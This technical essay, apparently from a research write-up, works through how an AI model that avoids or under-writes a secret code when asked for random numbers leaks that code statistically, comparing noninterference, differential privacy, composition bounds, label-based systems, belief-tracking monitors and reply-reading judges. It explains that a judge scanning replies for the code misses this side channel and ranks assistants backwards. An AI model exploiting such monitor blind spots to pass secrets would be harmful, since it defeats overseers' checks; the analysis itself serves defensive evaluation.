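If the code is 12, the assistant writes 47 with probability 1/99 and never writes 12. If the code is 47, it does the reverse. The other 98 numbers each have probability 1/99 in both cases, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is

½ (1/99 + 1/99) = 1/99.

Noninterference requires a distance of zero, so the assistant narrowly fails it. After one reply, a stranger guessing which of these two codes the assistant holds is right at most 50.5% of the time.

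A reply of 63 rules out 63 and leaves 99 equally likely codes. The chance of a correct guess rises from 1/100 to 1/99, so the reply leaks log₂(100/99), or about 0.0145 bits. After n replies, each wrong code is still possible with probability (98/99)ⁿ, and the average number of codes left is

1 + 99 (98/99)ⁿ.

That is about 37 after 100 replies and 1.6 after 500. On average, it takes 513 replies until only the true code remains.

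For n up to 99, any sequence of n replies fits at least one code, and under that code the sequence has probability (1/99)ⁿ. There are 100ⁿ sequences and each code has a prior of 1/100, so the best guess is right with probability (100/99)ⁿ/100. Each of the first 99 replies therefore multiplies this probability by 100/99, which adds the same 0.0145 bits of leakage each time.

Pure differential privacy fails for every finite ε, because a reply of 47 is possible when the code is 12 but impossible when the code is 47. The weaker version holds for each reply with ε = 0 and δ = 1/99. A larger ε wouldn't allow a smaller δ, because it would only scale a probability that is already zero. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) treats δ as a failure probability and suggests values such as 10⁻⁶, about ten thousand times smaller than 1/99.

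δ is also a poor guide to how bad a failure is. A second assistant could state the code outright in one reply out of 99 and otherwise send a fixed text. It would have the same distance of 1/99 between any two codes and the same δ. But one reply from it would double the stranger's chance of guessing the code, which is one bit of leakage. After 100 replies, the stranger would guess correctly 64% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the assistant that avoids the code.

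Over n replies, the distance between the views for 12 and 47 grows to 1 − (98/99)ⁿ, because the stranger can tell the two codes apart as soon as either number appears. Ghazi and Issa (2023) show in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* that a distance of η per reply can grow to at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, and this assistant reaches that limit with η = 1/99. The distance is 0.64 after 100 replies. Adding up δ over those replies would give a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing.

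A judge that searches the replies for the code finds nothing. After 10,000 replies without a hit, the operator can correctly conclude from the 3/n rule that the code appears in fewer than 0.03% of replies. But every other number appears in about 1% of them, so an observer can identify the code by its absence.

### A code that appears half as often

Suppose the assistant only partly avoids the code, writing it at half the chance rate. The code then has probability 1/200, and each other number has probability 199/19,800, or about 1.005%. This is a suppression of 0.5 by the measure in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, compared with 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.69 for GPT-5.4.

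The stranger can no longer rule anything out, so all hundred codes remain in the knowledge set however many replies arrive. Possibilistic secrecy therefore holds. Noninterference still fails, with a distance of 1/198. Differential privacy now holds for each reply with a finite ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

ε = ln((199/19,800) / (1/200)) = ln 2.01 ≈ 0.70.

One reply leaks about 0.0073 bits. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) proves a bound for a single secret value that, given ε alone, would permit a leak of up to 0.99 bits. An assistant that wrote the true code about twice as often as each other number would have the same ε and leak that much. Favouring the code leaks more than avoiding it because a favoured number points to one code, while an avoided number is hard to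 notice among many others.

The stranger's best guess is the number that has appeared least often. After 10,000 replies, the code has appeared about 50 times and each other number about 100 times. Chance typically shifts the code's count by about 7 and each other number's count by about 10, so the code almost always has the lowest count.

| Replies | Codes left if the code never appears | Correct guesses if it never appears | Correct guesses if it appears at half the rate |
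|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 1.6 | 74% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 99.8% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 99.8% |

To be right 99% of the time, the stranger needs about 840 replies from the first assistant and 8,000 from the half-rate one. Kaneko and Baldwin's bound for equally likely secrets gives minimums of 385 and 2,500. The bound is correct, but an operator who treated it as the number of replies an attacker needs would be too cautious by a factor of two or three.

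The judge now ranks the assistants backwards. In 10,000 replies from each assistant, it finds the code about 100 times for a neutral assistant that draws from all hundred numbers, about 50 times for the half-rate assistant, and never for the one that avoids the code completely.

An ordinary sampling setting can also turn the half-rate assistant into the stricter one. Suppose each number is a single token and the operator sets top-p to 0.99. The 99 other numbers have a combined probability of 99.5%, and any 98 of them total less than 99%, so the software keeps all 99 and drops the code. An observer can then identify the code after hundreds of replies instead of thousands, even if the operator meant only to remove unlikely words.

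These calculations assume that the assistant would otherwise choose every number equally often, but real models choose some numbers more often than others. A bias that is the same for every code reveals nothing about the code, but the stranger has to know the bias to tell which number is missing because of the code.

### How loose the sum of the ε values is

Adding up the ε of each reply gives a total of about 6,982 for 10,000 replies from the half-rate assistant. This total is correct as a worst case. If the assistant wrote 12 every time, each reply would multiply the odds of 47 against 12 by 2.01. But this is very unlikely, since even ten 12s in a row have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ when the code is 47. Steinke makes the same point about added noise.

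The typical evidence is much weaker. The log-odds of the true code against another number equal ε times the difference between their counts. After 10,000 replies, that difference averages about 50, so the log-odds are about 35, which is 1/198 of the simple sum.

Better accounting allows a small δ, here 10⁻⁶, for the rare sequences. The table applies four methods to the same 10,000 replies.

| Method | Total ε |
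|---|---|
| Simple addition | 6,982 |
| Advanced composition | 7,419 |
| Optimal composition using ε alone | about 2,650 |
| Exact composition using ε and total variation | about 76 |

The advanced formula, as *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives it, is

ε′ = ε √(2n ln(1/δ′)) + nε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is the extra failure probability. It does worse than simple addition here because its second term alone exceeds nε once ε is above ln 2, or about 0.693. The formula is meant for small values of ε. In the comparison in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), its results were only 30% to 40% above the optimum.

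The optimal rule in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) can't be improved if ε is all one knows. It must allow for an assistant whose every reply is evidence for one code or the other. But the half-rate assistant has a hundred possible replies, and for any two codes, only two of them are evidence either way. Ghazi and Issa's method accounts for this by using the total variation distance. It is exact for this assistant because any pair of codes produces the kind of distributions that their theorem treats as the worst case.

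After 10,000 replies, the choice of method hardly matters to the client, because even an ε of 76 allows the stranger to be practically certain. It matters much more at the start. Simple addition gives ten replies a total ε of 7, which would allow a correct guess 92% of the time, but the actual figure is 1.05%. An operator with a total budget of ε = 1 would have to stop the assistant after a single random number.

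### Releases, beliefs and labels

Under gradual release, the client would presumably not mark a random number as a release. The assistant that never writes the code then violates the condition with its first reply, which reduces the knowledge set from 100 codes to 99. The half-rate assistant never violates the possibilistic condition, even when the stranger is almost certain of the code. It would violate a version based on probabilities at the first reply, because a reply of 63, for example, lowers the probability that the code is 63 from 1% to 0.5%. If the client did mark every random number as a release, both assistants would satisfy both versions.

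A belief-tracking monitor handles repeated requests better. Suppose the client allows no code to have a probability above 5%. With the first assistant, the monitor permits replies until 20 codes remain, which takes about 161 replies on average, and refuses the rest. With the half-rate assistant, the monitor would divide a code's weight by 2.01 each time its number appears.

But the monitor has to know the assistant's habit. If its designer assumed that the assistant draws from all hundred numbers, every reply would seem uninformative and the monitor would never refuse. The monitor would also misjudge a stranger who has seen the client press 4 as the first digit. That stranger starts with ten possible codes at 10% each, which is already above the threshold.

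Both assistants satisfy explicit secrecy under the formal definition that accompanies FIDES. Costa and colleagues assume that a model always gives the same response to the same context, so the definition applies only once the random draws are fixed. A mailed number then counts as part of the command, like the copied diagnosis earlier, so the explicit knowledge set still contains all hundred codes after 10,000 replies. Garby and colleagues observe that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in a model's context.

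When the code is in the context, the labels in FIDES and LLMbda would block every reply to the stranger, even from the neutral assistant, whose numbers reveal nothing about the code. An LLMbda program can avoid this by asking for the number in a forked and cleared conversation, and FIDES can avoid it by hiding the code in a variable. The stranger then still gets random numbers, and their distribution is the same for every code, so noninterference holds exactly and ε is zero.

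A test with paired runs can detect the habit without any labels. The tester collects 500 numbers with the code set to 12 and 500 with it set to 47. The number 47 should appear about five times in the first set and never in the second. For the half-rate assistant, the tester needs several thousand numbers in each set to get a clear result. If 47 never appears in 10,000 replies with the code set to 47, the 3/n rule shows only that ε is at least about 3.5, although no finite ε holds for the first assistant.

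### The approaches side by side

The table compares the approaches as they apply to agents in general. "Labels" in the fourth column means someone has to label the data correctly.

| Approach | What it bounds | Observer | Assumptions about prior and model | Proof or measurement | Repeated use | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilistic secrecy | Which secrets the observer can rule out | Passive, with unlimited reasoning | No prior; all possible runs known | Proof | Covers whole runs, but ignores growing probabilities | Little for untruncated sampling, where it holds trivially |
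| Probabilistic noninterference | Any effect of the secret on the view | Passive; active if it covers every context | No prior; exact reply probabilities | Proof; tests can only refute it | No loss at distance zero; otherwise at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ | No visible reply may depend on the secret |
| Gradual release | When knowledge grows, but not how much | Passive, usually with perfect recall | No prior; known program | Proof | Releases can add up without limit | Small; someone must mark releases |
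| Belief tracking | Probability of each secret | Passive; separate belief for each observer | Correct prior and reply probabilities | Proof for small programs; estimate for free text | Carries the belief forward | Refusals, some of them unnecessary |
| Leakage in bits | Average gain in guessing | Passive, with one guess | Prior and reply probabilities | Either | At most the sum, for a uniform prior | None until the operator limits replies |
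| Explicit secrecy, as in FIDES | Secret data that tools copy to public places | Passive or active, but ignores the choice of actions | No prior; deterministic model; labels | Proof | No limit on implicit flows | 23 to 34 points fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent |
| Label-based noninterference, as in LLMbda | Effect on final outcomes, except through unfinished runs | Passive or active | No prior; any model behaviour; labels | Machine-checked proof | Each unfinished run can leak again | Blocks text written after reading the secret, unless the program releases it |
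| Differential privacy | Change in the odds between neighbouring contexts | Passive, with unlimited reasoning | Any prior; control over sampling | Proof; audits give a lower limit | ε adds up at worst; often much more slowly with a small δ | Small for facts that many records share; prohibitive for a credential |
| Judge that reads replies | Secrets that a reply states or implies | Reader without a trained decoder | A judge that reads well enough | Measurement | Misses clues spread over many replies | None as a test; as a filter, it can cause suppression |
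| Prompt-injection and extraction tests | Success rate of the tested attacks | The attackers in the test | Realistic secrets and attacks | Measurement | Rare leaks recur with enough attempts | None |
| Paired runs and trained decoders | Lower limit on what an observer can learn | Passive, with practice on the model | Test contexts that resemble real ones | Measurement | Weak leaks need many replies | None, but many model calls |
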